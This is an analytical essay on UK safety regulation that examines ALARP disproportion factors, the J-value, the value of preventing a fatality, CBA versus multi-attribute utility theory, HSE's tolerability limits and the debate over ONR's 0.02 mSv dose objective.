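Philip Thomas, an engineer and professor of risk management, developed the most ambitious alternative, the J-value (J stands for judgement), with colleagues at City University and later Bristol. *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value* (Thomas and Waddington, 2019) defines J as the actual cost of a safety measure divided by the most that it is reasonable to spend on it. If J is above 1, the operator should not, as a starting point, spend the money. If J is 1 or less, the expenditure is justifiable.

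The maximum comes from the Life Quality Index, which Canadian researchers devised in the 1990s. In its simplest form the index is G^q × X, where G is average income, X is remaining life expectancy and q is the weight given to income. A safety measure lengthens life a little and, because somebody has to pay for it, lowers income a little. The two effects cancel when the annual cost per person reaches:

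**Maximum reasonable spending = G × gain in life expectancy ÷ (q × X)**

Thomas and his colleagues obtain q from working hours. They assume people have settled on the balance of work and leisure that gives them the best quality of life. If people spend one-eighth of their lives working, q is 1/8 ÷ 7/8, or 1/7. A later version allows for the contribution of labour to national output and gives a q of 0.183.

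For a group of 10,000 people with an average income of £30,000 and 40 years left to live, a measure that adds a thousandth of a year (about nine hours) to each person's life expectancy justifies spending 30,000 × 0.001 ÷ (0.183 × 40) = £4.10 per person per year, or £41,000 for the group. An operator who spends £60,000 a year on it is spending too much, with a J-value of about 1.5. Spending £30,000 gives a J-value of about 0.7.

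The J-value therefore has no separate disproportion factor, and its margin for safety comes from valuing life more highly. Spackman calculated that the early J-value papers implied a VPF two to three times the transport department's £1.22 million, depending on the discount rate. Applying the same multiples to a VPF of £2 million would reduce the ratio for the £6 million measure from 3 to between 1 and 1.5. Similarly, Thomas and his colleagues suggested in a 2009 draft paper that their valuation might already include a disproportion factor of about 2, and said the point needed further study.

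They also asked how much more than the expected loss a company could sensibly spend to prevent a ruinous accident. They concluded that risk aversion has an upper limit. Their measure is the utility gained from installing a protection system, divided by the utility of the company's starting assets. For an accident that would cost 95% of those assets, this ratio rises with risk aversion, strengthening the case for protection, until it reaches a maximum they call the permission point. It then falls, and is practically zero by a risk aversion of about 1.2. They call this the point of indiscriminate decision, because the decision-maker can no longer tell protection from doing nothing. The University of Bristol's *Why we need a new science of safety* compares this state to panic.

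A limit on aversion would limit the factor. If aversion were at most 1.2, the factors for losses of 50%, 90% and 99% would be at most about 1.5, 3.2 and 7.6. According to Thomas and Jones (2011), in *Response to "Review of the J-value literature"*, a £10 billion company would pay up to 1.04 times the expected loss to avoid a one-in-100 chance of losing £0.95 billion, and up to 3.8 times to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of losing £9.5 billion. By the method used for the table, those multiples correspond to aversions of roughly 0.8 and 1.1, which differ because Thomas and Jones let aversion grow with the share of wealth at stake. Thomas also applied the idea to the 2010 Macondo oil spill and found, according to the Hazards Forum's *Managing the risks and consequences of a large polluting accident*, that BP should have been prepared to spend well above the expected loss, up to a defined limit.

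Ayres and Sandilya (1986) had already shown, in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, that maximising expected utility, as then practised, limits the share of utility that anyone may give up to prevent a catastrophe. The limit falls in proportion to the catastrophe's probability, so a very unlikely catastrophe justifies only a very small budget. They presented this as a warning about the method, whereas Thomas regards his limit as a protection against overspending.

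### Spackman's criticism and the reply

Spackman wrote the review while the Ministry of Defence was looking for a better rationale for spending heavily on the safety of its submarine reactors. He praised the early J-value papers for exposing wide differences in what regulators spend to save a life. He accepted that the risk multipliers were correct for the utility functions assumed, but he rejected most of the rest.

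Spackman's most damaging technical objection concerns the limit on aversion. Utility has no natural zero, so only differences between utilities are meaningful, and dividing by the utility of the starting assets gives a number that depends on the unit of money. In his example, an owner with an aversion of 1.5 loses half of £10 million in assets. The loss is 0.013% of the original utility when money is counted in pounds and 19% when it is counted in millions. The point of indiscriminate decision disappears when the unit changes.

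Thomas and Jones reply that they never use absolute utility, but measure the utility of the assets relative to the utility of having £1, or nothing, and compare these differences. They would fix the unit at the smallest sum that makes a perceptible difference to an average adult, which they put at about £1 in the UK. This answers the charge of mathematical error, but the limit still looks weak. It is hard to see why the smallest sum an ordinary person notices should determine how much a £10 billion company may spend on preventing an explosion. Spackman's own calculation of what an owner with an aversion of 1.5 would pay also shows that such an owner can rank the options.

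They also disagree about whether organisations have utility functions. Spackman argues that governments should normally maximise expected value, because no single public project threatens the state, and that a company's fear of bankruptcy does not follow a smooth curve. Thomas and Jones cite a classic game theory text in which any organisation with a unified interest can count as an individual, and they point out, correctly, that insurers routinely use utility functions. Neither side addresses the harder question for ALARP, which is why an operator's fear of bankruptcy should affect what it owes to people living nearby.

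Spackman favours an aversion value of 1.5 or slightly more, relying partly on income tax schedules, which imply about 1.4 across many rich countries. He gives little weight to a survey of older Americans about gambles with their income, which implied 4.2. Thomas and Jones get 0.82 to 0.85 and note that the Treasury had lowered its central figure from 1.5 to 1.0. In the table, increasing aversion from 0.83 to 1.5 raises the factor for a 90% loss from 2.1 to 4.8.

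Choosing an aversion to decide how much to spend on safety also means taking a position on redistribution. Thomas and Jones acknowledge that the choice has political implications. Using British incomes in 2008, they calculate that at an aversion of 1.5, an equal distribution would deliver the same welfare with 38% less national income. At 0.83 the figure is 22%.

Thomas and Jones say that their figures are within 20% of the Treasury's, but even a gap that small can greatly change the maximum reasonable spending, because in the J-value formula q equals 1 minus the aversion. At an aversion of 0.82, q is 0.18. As aversion approaches the Treasury's 1.0, q approaches zero and the maximum reasonable spending grows without limit. Spackman also objects that the index confines aversion to values below 1, although he reads the evidence as strongly favouring values above 1. He thinks that people's working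 hours are weak evidence of what they would pay for safety, since many have no real choice about how long they work.

The reply is stronger on delayed deaths. Thomas and Jones complain that Spackman passed over eight J-value papers on radiation, which mostly kills decades after exposure. The VPF gives the same value to a fatal accident at 40 and to a death at 70 caused by an exposure 30 years earlier. The J-value gives less weight to the later death because fewer years of life are lost, whereas HSE's cancer multiplier raises the value of such a death. Thomas and Jones also point out that Spackman objected in principle to valuing a life by the years remaining, yet shortly before his review he had joined Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes in recommending to HSE a model that did so.

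Lind, one of the originators of the Canadian index, also defended the J-value in *Comments on "Review of the J-value literature"*. Spackman replied in June 2014, in *Review of the J-value literature* (the regulator's web page about the report), that the criticisms all came from misreading the report and that HSE had not asked him to examine delayed deaths. He called the J-value framework a distraction.

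Jones-Lee and Susan Chilton renewed the criticism of the J-value in 2017. They imagined a 40-year-old who can halve the risk of death either in the coming year, when it is about 14 in 10,000, or in the year after turning 80, when it is about 660 in 10,000. The later reduction adds about six times as much life expectancy, even after allowing for the chance of dying before 80. They doubted that people would value the two in that proportion. Thomas and Waddington respond that removing a risk some 40 times larger would cost far more, so the J-value would favour acting now. They may well be right about the recommendation, but their response does not answer the objection to the valuation, which is that the J-value treats equal gains in life expectancy as equally valuable, apart from any discounting, whether or not people care when the risk is reduced.

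### The survey behind the British VPF

Thomas and his colleagues also argue that the established method is no better founded than theirs. The British VPF rests on the 1997 road-injury survey by Jones-Lee and colleagues, which asked 167 people about two injuries of different severity.

Thomas and Vaughan reanalysed the data. Each person's answers give two separate estimates of how they trade wealth against the chance of suffering the worse injury, and the two should agree if the method works. The estimates were very different and barely correlated. In about 30% of cases, people said they would pay at least as much to avoid an injury as they would accept for enduring it, which the standard utility functions do not allow. Some of the functions also implied levels of wealth that the survey team accepted were "ridiculously low".

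The survey team has defended its work twice. It conceded a "definite and seemingly systematic divergence" between the two calculations but stood by the method. In the second defence, Jones-Lee and Loomes argued about which utility functions suit the awkward answers, and whether a person's wealth can legitimately be inferred from them. Thomas and Vaughan consider both matters secondary to the failed consistency check, and they seem right. A 2011 report for the Department for Transport, which shared authors with the survey, had advised against conducting a new full-scale study soon.

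Each side is defending its own method, and the failure of one does not validate the other, but it does make the VPF a poor baseline for measuring disproportion. Thomas's group argued in 2017 that the team had rejected the wrong one of two surveys, and that the other, on a modern interpretation, puts the VPF between £16 million and £22 million. With a VPF of £20 million, the £6 million measure has a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.3, so the operator would have to install it under any disproportion factor from 1 to 10.

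### Use by regulators

No British regulator appears to have adopted either the J-value as a legal threshold or a disproportion factor derived from risk aversion. Economists across government departments discussed and broadly supported Spackman's conclusions, according to the regulator's page. Thomas and Jones themselves expected regulators to keep using wider judgement, including social and political considerations, with the J-value as a strong central input.

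A regulator could still use the algebra to find out what an existing factor assumes. If inspectors apply a factor of 10 because an accident would be ruinous, they can ask whether it would destroy 90% of somebody's wealth, and whose. Spackman recommends the more practical course of identifying the costs that appraisers leave out. Ministry of Defence guidance, for example, allows the cost of training replacements for highly skilled staff to raise the VPF from around £1 million to several million. If the £6 million measure saved a submariner whose replacement would cost £4 million to train, the benefit would be £6 million and the ratio would be 1.

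The railway industry has gone furthest in separating the law from public feeling. Its 2008 guidance, which Spackman quotes, excluded societal concern from the decision about what is reasonably practicable, but allowed companies to consider it for commercial reasons. A train company could therefore treat public horror at a disaster as a matter of reputation, while HSE's inspectors of chemical plants were applying a higher factor to accidents that might kill many people.

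## Cost-benefit and multi-attribute readings of the same test

The railway guidance excluded public feeling from the legal calculation, but *Edwards* does not settle what the calculation should include. Asquith told the mine owner to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, without giving a unit for comparing them.

Analysts read his instruction in two ways. On the cost-benefit reading, they convert everything into money, divide the cost by the benefit and compare the ratio with a disproportion factor. On the multi-attribute reading, they score each option on several criteria, such as worker risk, public risk, cost, delay and public concern, and combine the scores using weights. The fullest version of this approach is multi-attribute utility theory (MAUT), which takes both scores and weights from the decision-maker's preferences.

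French, Atherton and Bedford compared the two methods in *A comparison of CBA and MAUT for ALARP decision-making* (1999) and returned to the subject in a 2005 article. In *Multiattribute Risk Analysis in Nuclear Emergency Management* (2000), Hämäläinen, Lindstedt and Sinkko applied MAUT to choosing a strategy for protecting the population after a simulated nuclear accident. Duffy and Black, in *Structured Decision Making* (2025), propose it for decisions under the American ALARA rule. Cleaning up a contaminated site can expose workers to radiation and require transporting waste by road, and Duffy and Black point out that the US nuclear regulator accepts that some such effects are hard to measure in money.

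### How MAUT works

Suppose the £6 million measure from the earlier example consists of £5 million of construction and a three-month delay that costs the operator £1 million. It prevents 1.05 expected deaths among the plant's neighbours, but installing it causes 0.05 expected deaths among workers, so it averts one expected death overall. It also reassures the neighbours, which the money calculation leaves out.

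The group making the decision first chooses the attributes and sets a range for each, from the worst level worth considering to the best. Public concern has no natural unit, so the group rates it from 0 (organised opposition) to 100 (no concern).

The second step is to turn each attribute into a utility between 0 and 100. The analyst might ask the group whether it would rather pay £5 million for certain or toss a coin between paying nothing and paying £10 million. If the group is indifferent, £5 million gets a score of 50. In a simpler method, the analyst leaves out the gambles and asks only how much better one level is than another. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) calls the results value functions and warns that they do not capture attitudes to risk. Both utility and value functions can be curved. In the guide's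 example of a crisis response service, raising throughput from 80 to 100 calls an hour is worth 50 points, but raising it from 180 to 200 is worth only about 10. The example here uses straight lines.

The third step is to set the weights. Asking people how important safety is compared with cost is a poor way to do this, because nearly everyone says it is very important. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) gives the example of a family choosing a car. If all the cars are about equally safe, safety should have little weight in the choice, however much the family cares about it. Analysts therefore use swing weights, which measure how much it matters to move an attribute from the worst end of its range to the best.

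Suppose the group thinks the swing in cost, from £10 million to nothing, matters most, and gives it 100. It gives 80 to removing two expected deaths among the public, 40 to public concern, 20 to avoiding six months of delay and 10 to removing a quarter of an expected death among workers. Dividing each number by the total of 250 gives weights that add up to 1. In the table, the scores out of 100 are in brackets.

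| Attribute | Worst to best | Without the measure | With the measure | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public risk (expected deaths) | 2 to 0 | 1.25 (37.5) | 0.2 (90) | 0.32 |
| Worker risk (expected deaths) | 0.25 to 0 | 0.05 (80) | 0.1 (60) | 0.04 |
| Construction cost | £10m to £0 | £0 (100) | £5m (50) | 0.40 |
| Delay | 6 months to 0 | 0 (100) | 3 months (50) | 0.08 |
| Public concern (rating) | 0 to 100 | 20 (20) | 80 (80) | 0.16 |

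Finally, the analyst multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

**Overall score = (w₁ × u₁) + (w₂ × u₂) + … + (wₙ × uₙ)**

Here each w is a weight and each u is the option's utility on that attribute.

Adding scores in this way is valid only if the rate at which the group would trade one attribute for another does not depend on the level of any third attribute, a condition called mutual preferential independence. According to the Government Analysis Function, a practical sign that this condition has failed is that people asked to compare two attributes reply "it depends".

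The additive formula needs a stricter condition when utilities are based on gambles. Suppose one coin toss leads to either both many deaths and a public outcry, or neither, while a second coin toss decides which one of the two happens. The formula treats these gambles as equally good, so it does not suit a group that especially wants to avoid having both troubles at once.

### A measure that CBA refuses and MAUT requires

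If the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) is set at £2 million, the measure costs three times its safety benefit, a disproportion ratio of 3. If the risk to the public is low and the inspector uses HSE's Sizewell factor of 2, the operator may refuse the measure because its ratio exceeds that factor. Under multi-attribute utility theory (MAUT), the plant scores 66.4 without the measure and 68.0 with it, so the operator should install it.

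The group values lives the same as the inspector does. Under its weights, preventing two expected deaths is worth 80% of £10 million, or £4 million each, which is the VPF multiplied by the factor of 2. It also values the delay at £1 million, as the operator does. The verdicts differ only because the group included public concern. At these weights, an improvement across the full scale of concern is worth £4 million, so the improvement from 20 to 80 is worth £2.4 million, slightly more than the £2 million by which the measure fell short.

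The verdict changes when the group lowers the swing for public concern from 40 to 33.3, which reduces its weight from 16% to about 13.7% once the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. A group that chose 30 would refuse the measure, and anyone would probably struggle to show that 40 is right and 30 is wrong. The shape of a utility curve can matter just as much. If the group scored a £5 million cost at 45 instead of 50, the total with the measure would fall to 66.0 and the operator could again refuse.

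There is also good reason to distrust the swing of 40 for public concern, because it may count some deaths twice. Neighbours worry about the plant partly because it might kill them, and the group has already counted those deaths. If half of the weight on public concern reflects fear of the same deaths, the swing should be 20, and the measure fails. The UK government tells analysts to avoid criteria where performance on one directly affects another, but in safety decisions public risk and public concern are bound to be connected. The group would need to define concern narrowly, for example as distrust of the operator.

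The example also goes against official advice by including cost among the weighted attributes. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts to keep costs and any benefits they can express in money separate, and to score only the rest. An analyst who followed this advice and kept the factor of 2 would find that the measure costs £2 million more than the operator has to spend to avert one death. The group would then have to decide whether reassuring the neighbours is worth £2 million. That question is much easier to discuss than a weight of 13.7%, though people could still reasonably disagree about the answer.

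### Rewriting the factor as a weight

The cost-benefit and multi-attribute readings give the same answer when they count the same effects at the same rates. If appraisers had valued the reassurance at £1.2 million, the measure's total benefit would have been £3.2 million. Its cost would then have been about 1.9 times its benefit, below the factor of 2, so the operator would have had to install it.

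For a decision about only cost and deaths, with straight-line utilities, the conversion is exact:

**Disproportion factor × VPF = (weight on deaths ÷ weight on cost) × (range of cost ÷ range of deaths)**

In the example, the group values each public death at (0.32 ÷ 0.40) × (£10 million ÷ 2), or £4 million. To reproduce HSE's factor of 10 for high risks, it would have to value each death at £20 million by giving the swing in public deaths four times the weight of the swing in cost.

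The conversion also shows how a group can change the factor without noticing. If the analyst extends the cost range to £20 million and the group keeps its old weights, the value of averting a death doubles to £8 million and the factor rises from 2 to 4. A regulator who wanted consistent decisions would need to publish the ranges along with the weights, because the same weights imply different values when the ranges change.

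HSE's sliding factor is harder to convert. Suppose two measures each avert one expected death, but the first protects 100 people who each face a high risk and the second protects 10,000 people who each face a low one. HSE would expect the operator to spend more on the first. The rate at which cost trades against expected deaths therefore depends on individual risk. This violates mutual preferential independence, so no single set of additive weights will reproduce HSE's rule. At a single plant with a fixed number of neighbours, a curved utility for public risk could reproduce it, because individual risk and expected deaths rise together. Across plants, the analyst would need a more complicated formula or different weights for different levels of individual risk.

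A factor that stands in for omitted effects does not convert well either. In *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation*, which the regulator commissioned, Radov, Spackman and Koenig (2016) suggest that factors of 2 to 10 may partly allow for effects that appraisers have not valued, such as the damage a major accident would do to the nuclear industry and to energy policy. They accept the need for an allowance but think that a multiplier "risks appearing arbitrary". The example supports their concern. An inspector could allow for public concern by raising the factor from 2 to just above 3, and the operator would then have to install the measure. But at that factor the operator would also have to install another £6 million measure that averted one death and did not reduce public concern. Under the group's weights, the operator would have to install only the first measure.

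It is also unclear where "gross disproportion" belongs in MAUT. The method recommends whichever option scores higher, even if the difference is small. If the group's honest preferences contain no special bias towards safety, it will be applying a disproportion factor of 1, which is laxer than the law as HSE understands it. The analyst could ask the group to build the bias into its weights, as the group in the example did, or add a margin for safety afterwards, but doing both would count the bias twice.

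The margin can be a ratio of differences in score but not of total scores, because the zero on each scale is only the worst level that the group chose to consider. A plant that scores 60 is therefore not twice as good as one that scores 30. In the example, the measure gains 26.4 weighted points on public risk and public concern and loses 24.8 on the other attributes. A regulator could require the losses to be some multiple of the gains before excusing the operator, but would have to choose the multiple.

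The methods also differ in whose preferences count. The VPF comes from surveys of the public, though shaky ones, whereas the weights in a multi-criteria analysis normally come from a small group of informed people. In ALARP decisions the duty-holder prepares the case, so the group could consist largely of the operator's managers. They would be deciding how much their company should spend to protect people outside the group. An operator could invite neighbours and workers to take part, but another plant with different participants might well arrive at different weights for the same risk.

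### Holistic ALARP and quantitative CBA

Ale, Hartford and Slater (2015) begin *ALARP and CBA all in the same game* by observing that the two "seem to occupy the extremes" of decision-making, with ALARP at the qualitative and holistic end. Alakbarli, Hamedanian and Guarascio summarise this contrast in *ALARP in Engineering*, a paper on fire and tunnel safety. In their summary, ALARP rests on principles and need not lead to the same predictable outcome each time, while CBA is quantitative, limited and sharply defined. They add that the two look separate at first but are connected when people actually make decisions.

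The contrast describes how people often work, but it is between a legal test and a method for applying that test. An operator who calculates a ratio of 3 is still applying Asquith's test. The numbers also depend on judgments about which deaths to count, what the delay costs and how large a factor to use. MAUT makes the contrast look even weaker, because it is as quantitative as CBA and can include as many considerations as the most holistic discussion.

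Alakbarli and colleagues also attribute to Ale, Hartford and Slater a distinction that HSE does not make in practice. On this view, ALARP applies to the level of risk, which is nearly objective, whereas "so far as is reasonably practicable" applies to being safe, which depends on values. If that is right, CBA suits the first better than the second. HSE avoids the problem by treating the two as one test, but a single calculation then has to cover both the size of a risk and people's views about what is safe.

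### HSE's limits on CBA

HSE's principles for CBA state that an analysis cannot be the sole argument for an ALARP decision, and that a duty-holder cannot use one to undermine existing standards and good practice. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the employer cannot justify leaving it off by citing a ratio of 12. In the example, the operator could not refuse the £6 million measure solely because 3 is greater than 2. HSE does not require duty-holders to use MAUT or any other particular method for the rest of the argument.

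By contrast, the UK government says that under the Treasury's rules for public spending, analysts may use multi-criteria methods to narrow a long list of options but must use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis to appraise the shortlist. A publicly funded nuclear site could be subject to both sets of rules. They are compatible, because the Treasury wants good value from a limited budget while HSE wants to know whether the operator has met a legal duty. However, an analysis that satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

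Industry practice is closer to HSE's position. For *How can health care organisations make and justify decisions about risk reduction?* (2017), Sujan, Habli and colleagues interviewed 21 people in aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals, and road and rail transport. Companies mostly used quantitative CBA when the risk was high, the measure was expensive and a qualitative assessment had not settled the matter. Even then, the result was usually not the only basis for the decision. A chemical engineer described measures that moved risk from one group of people to another, or from people to the environment, and had only seen companies make qualitative arguments about these. The £6 million measure similarly puts installers at risk to protect neighbours. CBA subtracts one group's expected deaths from the other's, whereas MAUT at least records them in separate rows.

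Those who want more CBA reply that it makes decisions more consistent. HSE says that it allows comparisons between safety measures "on a consistent basis", and UKOPA (2006) slides list consistency among its advantages. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission called CBA the heart of ALARP, though they added that ALARP involves more than CBA. They argued in a preliminary paper, CPUC (2015), that regulators deciding what customers should pay for safety would benefit from solid, quantifiable justifications. Radov and colleagues found that ONR inspectors seldom compared costs and benefits explicitly and normally did not need to know the costs. Radov and colleagues accepted that good practice usually keeps costs proportionate, but thought that deliberately disregarding cost made efficient decisions less likely.

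This reply is persuasive where operators use the same inputs. Two companies that share a VPF, a discount rate and a disproportion factor have fewer ways to disagree than two that each choose five weights. But companies do not always use the same VPF. Sujan and colleagues found that organisations started from about £1 million and sometimes raised it out of caution, for ethical reasons or to protect their reputations. An interviewee from the petrochemical industry said that a company might use CBA to persuade its board to spend money, rather than to show that a cost was grossly disproportionate. The researchers warn that, in the extreme case, people may see CBA as a way to get the answer they want by adjusting the assumptions. Regulators tended to question the qualitative risk assessment instead of the CBA, because the assumptions in that assessment largely determined the CBA's numbers.

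These are the opinions of 21 people, and they do not show whether teams using CBA agree more often than teams using MAUT or plain argument. A fair test would give several teams the same plant and compare their verdicts. Meanwhile, a regulator could get much of the benefit of both methods by setting the monetary inputs and asking operators to list separately whatever those inputs leave out. For the £6 million measure, an inspector would see a £2 million shortfall and a description of the neighbours' concern, and would have to say whether that concern counts in law and whether it is worth £2 million.

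## Where the intolerable and broadly acceptable limits come from

HSE uses three figures to set its tolerability bands for individual risk, the yearly chance that an exposed person dies. It treats a risk as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for any substantial group of workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. For both groups, it treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. HSE also has a limit for societal risk, the chance of accidents that kill many people at once: it regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

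### Comparisons with mining, roads and Canvey Island

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the Sizewell B inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risks from nuclear power stations, as Fingleton recounts. HSE published them as *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988 and revised the document in 1992. It extended the approach to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

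HSE based the 1 in 1,000 limit on roughly the risk that the most exposed groups already faced in dangerous industries such as mining. It set the limit for the public ten times lower, because other people impose the risk on them. That was close to an average person's yearly chance of dying on the roads. One in a million was about the chance of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home. HSE based the societal figure on the risk that society had tolerated at Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where oil and chemical installations stood near houses. It had studied the area around 1980.

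These comparisons show what people put up with, which may be more than they would have accepted if asked. A miner, for example, may have had no other work. The comparison with mining is also dated. HSE said in 2001 that most industries kept risks well below its upper limits, but it did not change them.

### What changes at a limit

Above the upper limit, the operator must normally reduce the risk or stop the activity, whatever the cost. Below it, the operator can take cost into account, and the disproportion factor depends on how far the risk is from each limit.

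Moving a limit therefore changes the factor for every risk in the band. The £6 million measure from the earlier example has a ratio of 3 and addresses a risk of 1 in 100,000. Suppose the factor is 1 at the lower limit and 10 at the upper limit, and grows by the same multiple with each tenfold increase in risk. For a member of the public, the factor at 1 in 100,000 is then about 3.2, which is above the ratio, so the operator must install the measure. For a worker, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, so the factor rises more slowly. It is about 2.2 at the same risk, which is below the ratio, so the operator can refuse.

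An owner's obligations also change abruptly at the upper limit. Suppose one plant exposes its neighbours to a yearly risk of 99 in a million and another to 101 in a million. At each plant, the cheapest available measure would reduce the risk slightly and cost 50 times its benefit. The owner of the first plant can almost certainly refuse, while the owner of the second must install the measure or close. Yet the risks differ by only 2 in a million a year, which is worth £4 a year per neighbour at a VPF of £2 million. Estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten, so nobody could be confident that the second plant was more dangerous.

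Nuclear inspectors make this jump less abrupt. ONR's Safety Assessment Principles contain nine numerical targets, each with an upper "Basic Safety Level" and a lower "Basic Safety Objective". According to Fingleton, a plant that misses an upper level may keep running if its operator has no reasonably practicable remedy in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk as soon as it can. But operators must meet the two upper levels that are also legal dose limits. This approach is more sensible than closing a plant over 2 in a million, but it means cost and difficulty still count above the upper level.

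### Adding and dividing risks

The band a risk falls into also depends on how an assessor divides it up. Suppose a chemical works runs ten processes, each of which adds 0.9 in a million to every neighbour's yearly risk of death. Each process is broadly acceptable when assessed separately, but together they add 9 in a million, which is tolerable only if the company has reduced the risk to ALARP.

Suppose the company could halve the risk from any one process for £67,500. Over 30 years, one process would be expected to kill 1,000 × 0.0000009 × 30 = 0.027 neighbours. Halving the risk averts 0.0135 deaths, worth £27,000, so the ratio of cost to benefit is 2.5. The ratio stays the same if the company assesses all ten processes together, because the cost and the benefit both grow tenfold. But the factor changes. For one process, at 0.9 in a million, it is about 1, and an inspector would not normally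 press for the reduction anyway. For all ten, at 9 in a million, it is 1.7, 3.0 or 5.3, depending on which of the three curves described earlier the inspector uses. Two of those factors exceed 2.5, and under those curves the company must spend the money.

A regulator can stop this by insisting on a total for the whole site, but that doesn't limit the combined risk from neighbouring sites run by different companies. If two companies each expose the same house to a risk of 60 in a million, both are within the public limit, but the household faces 120 in a million, which exceeds it. Radiation protection has a partial solution. The legal limit on a member of the public's dose is 1 millisievert (mSv) a year, and the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which recommends standards to governments, advises planning for no more than 0.3 mSv from any single source. Three sources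 can each reach 0.3 mSv without breaking the overall limit. A safety regulator could limit other risks by source in the same way, but would have to decide how many sources to allow for.

A plant can also pass the individual risk test and fail the societal one, or the reverse. A plant with 3,000 neighbours might have one possible accident, which has a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 60 of them. The average neighbour's annual risk is 60/3,000 × 1/4,000, or 5 in a million, near the bottom of the tolerable band. But an accident that kills more than 50 people is intolerable at any frequency above 1 in 5,000 a year, so the plant fails the societal test. A remote plant that exposes only a family of four to an annual risk of 2 in 10,000 each fails the individual test but passes the societal one, because it could never kill 50 people.

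An assessor can apply both tests and use the stricter result. But the societal figure is a single point, so someone has to extend it to cover larger accidents. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an accident that kills 500 people is 1 in 50,000 per year. If it falls with the square of the number, the limit is 1 in 500,000. A 1 in 100,000 annual chance of such an accident would be within the first limit but above the second.

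### Melchers's objections and the defence of convention

In *On the ALARP approach to risk management* (2001), the Australian engineer Robert Melchers questioned the basis of such limits on grounds of representativeness, morality and practicality. He also warned that the criteria can seem to have been negotiated out of public view.

The objection about representativeness concerns whose tolerance the limits express. Nobody polled the miners or the residents of Canvey Island. A limit based on an average person can also misstate the risk to particular groups. DESNZ's *NGO Forum* (2026) records a May 2026 meeting at which campaigners asked the energy department what allowance it had made for women's greater sensitivity to radiation. The recorded answer lists the dose limits and does not mention women.

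The moral objection is clear if 10,000 people in a town each face the maximum public risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. About one of them will die each year, perhaps so that other people can have electricity or chemicals. HSE would still require the operator to do everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk, and it expects few real risks to be so high. But it allows that death if preventing it would cost enough, and a comparison with the risk on the roads is a weak justification to offer the victim's family.

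Nobody can observe a risk of 1 in a million at a single plant, so engineers have to estimate it from models of rare failures. If that estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000.

The complaint about negotiation is less justified for HSE's general limits than for decisions about individual plants. HSE published the limits, invited comments and revised the document four years later. At an individual plant, the operator and an inspector agree on which accidents to count or where one activity ends and another begins. The public rarely sees them do this, and those choices can matter as much as the limit.

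A defender of the limits can reply that they are conventions, like speed limits. There is no deep reason to set a speed limit at 30 miles an hour instead of 28, and drivers manage well enough as long as the number is public and stable. This is a good answer to the complaint that 1 in 1,000 is arbitrary. It is a weaker answer to the moral objection, since a public and stable limit can still be too high. The analogy also fails on measurement, because police and drivers agree on how to measure speed, whereas the chemical company and its inspector may not agree on whether they are looking at one risk or ten.

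### The dispute over 0.02 millisieverts

The nuclear industry is now testing how stable these conventions are. ONR converted HSE's limit of 1 in a million into a radiation dose using the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every extra unit of dose adds the same risk of fatal cancer, however small the dose. The model puts that risk at 5% per sievert, or 0.005% per millisievert:

**Dose = 0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 mSv a year**

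ONR made this its Basic Safety Objective for the dose that anyone outside a site receives from its normal operation. The table uses the same conversion to compare this dose with others that Fingleton and ONR cite. The risk shown is the chance that one year's dose eventually causes a fatal cancer.

| Yearly dose | Risk per million people | What the dose represents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 mSv | 1 | ONR's existing off-site objective |
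| 0.1 mSv | 5 | ONR's proposed replacement |
| 0.3 mSv | 15 | Recommended maximum for the public from one source |
| 1 mSv | 50 | Legal limit for the public |
| 2.7 mSv | 135 | Average UK dose from all sources |
| 20 mSv | 1,000 | Legal limit for workers |

The risk at the legal dose limit for workers is equal to HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000, and the risk at the public dose limit is half of HSE's 1 in 10,000. The average dose comes almost entirely from nature and medicine, and its risk is above the level HSE considers intolerable to impose on the public.

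Fingleton calls 0.02 mSv overly conservative because it is less than a hundredth of the average dose. The UK government agreed in March 2026 and complained that the nuclear sector's interpretation of HSE's terms had "drifted over time" towards excessive caution. But the average dose doesn't show how much a power station should be allowed to add, because people cannot avoid most natural radiation and usually benefit from medical scans. The government also said that the target leads regulators to impose upgrades with no health benefits, yet it kept the linear model, under which every reduction in dose has some benefit. Under that model, cutting the dose to 10,000 neighbours from 0.1 to 0.02 mSv would avert 0.04 deaths a year, worth £80,000 at a VPF of £2 million. The ICRP warns against adding up very small doses to predict deaths because the model is so uncertain at that level, which is a reason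 to doubt the benefit but not to assume it is zero.

"Drift" is also an odd word for a figure that follows directly from HSE's limit and the standard model. Fingleton has better evidence of drift elsewhere. The nuclear regulator lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed. Fingleton also found that operators and regulators treat the objectives as targets to meet, although defenders of the objectives say they only tell inspectors when to stop pressing.

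Even the minister responsible, Lord Vallance, misdescribed the figure. In the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 27 April, he called 0.02 mSv the exposure "allowed" near a site, but the legal limit is 1 mSv, fifty times as much.

### What the government and ONR have published

The government promised an independent expert panel that would report by June 2026 on how the nuclear sector applies the tolerability bands. It asked the panel to compare ONR's approach with those of foreign nuclear regulators and of British regulators in other fields, including medicine. The panel would also consider whether HSE's framework properly balances nuclear risks against benefits, and whether regulators should derive numerical targets from it. But the government ruled out changes to HSE's bands, their numerical boundaries, the legal dose limits and the linear model. With the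 boundary and the model fixed, the conversion can only give 0.02 mSv, so a higher figure would need another basis.

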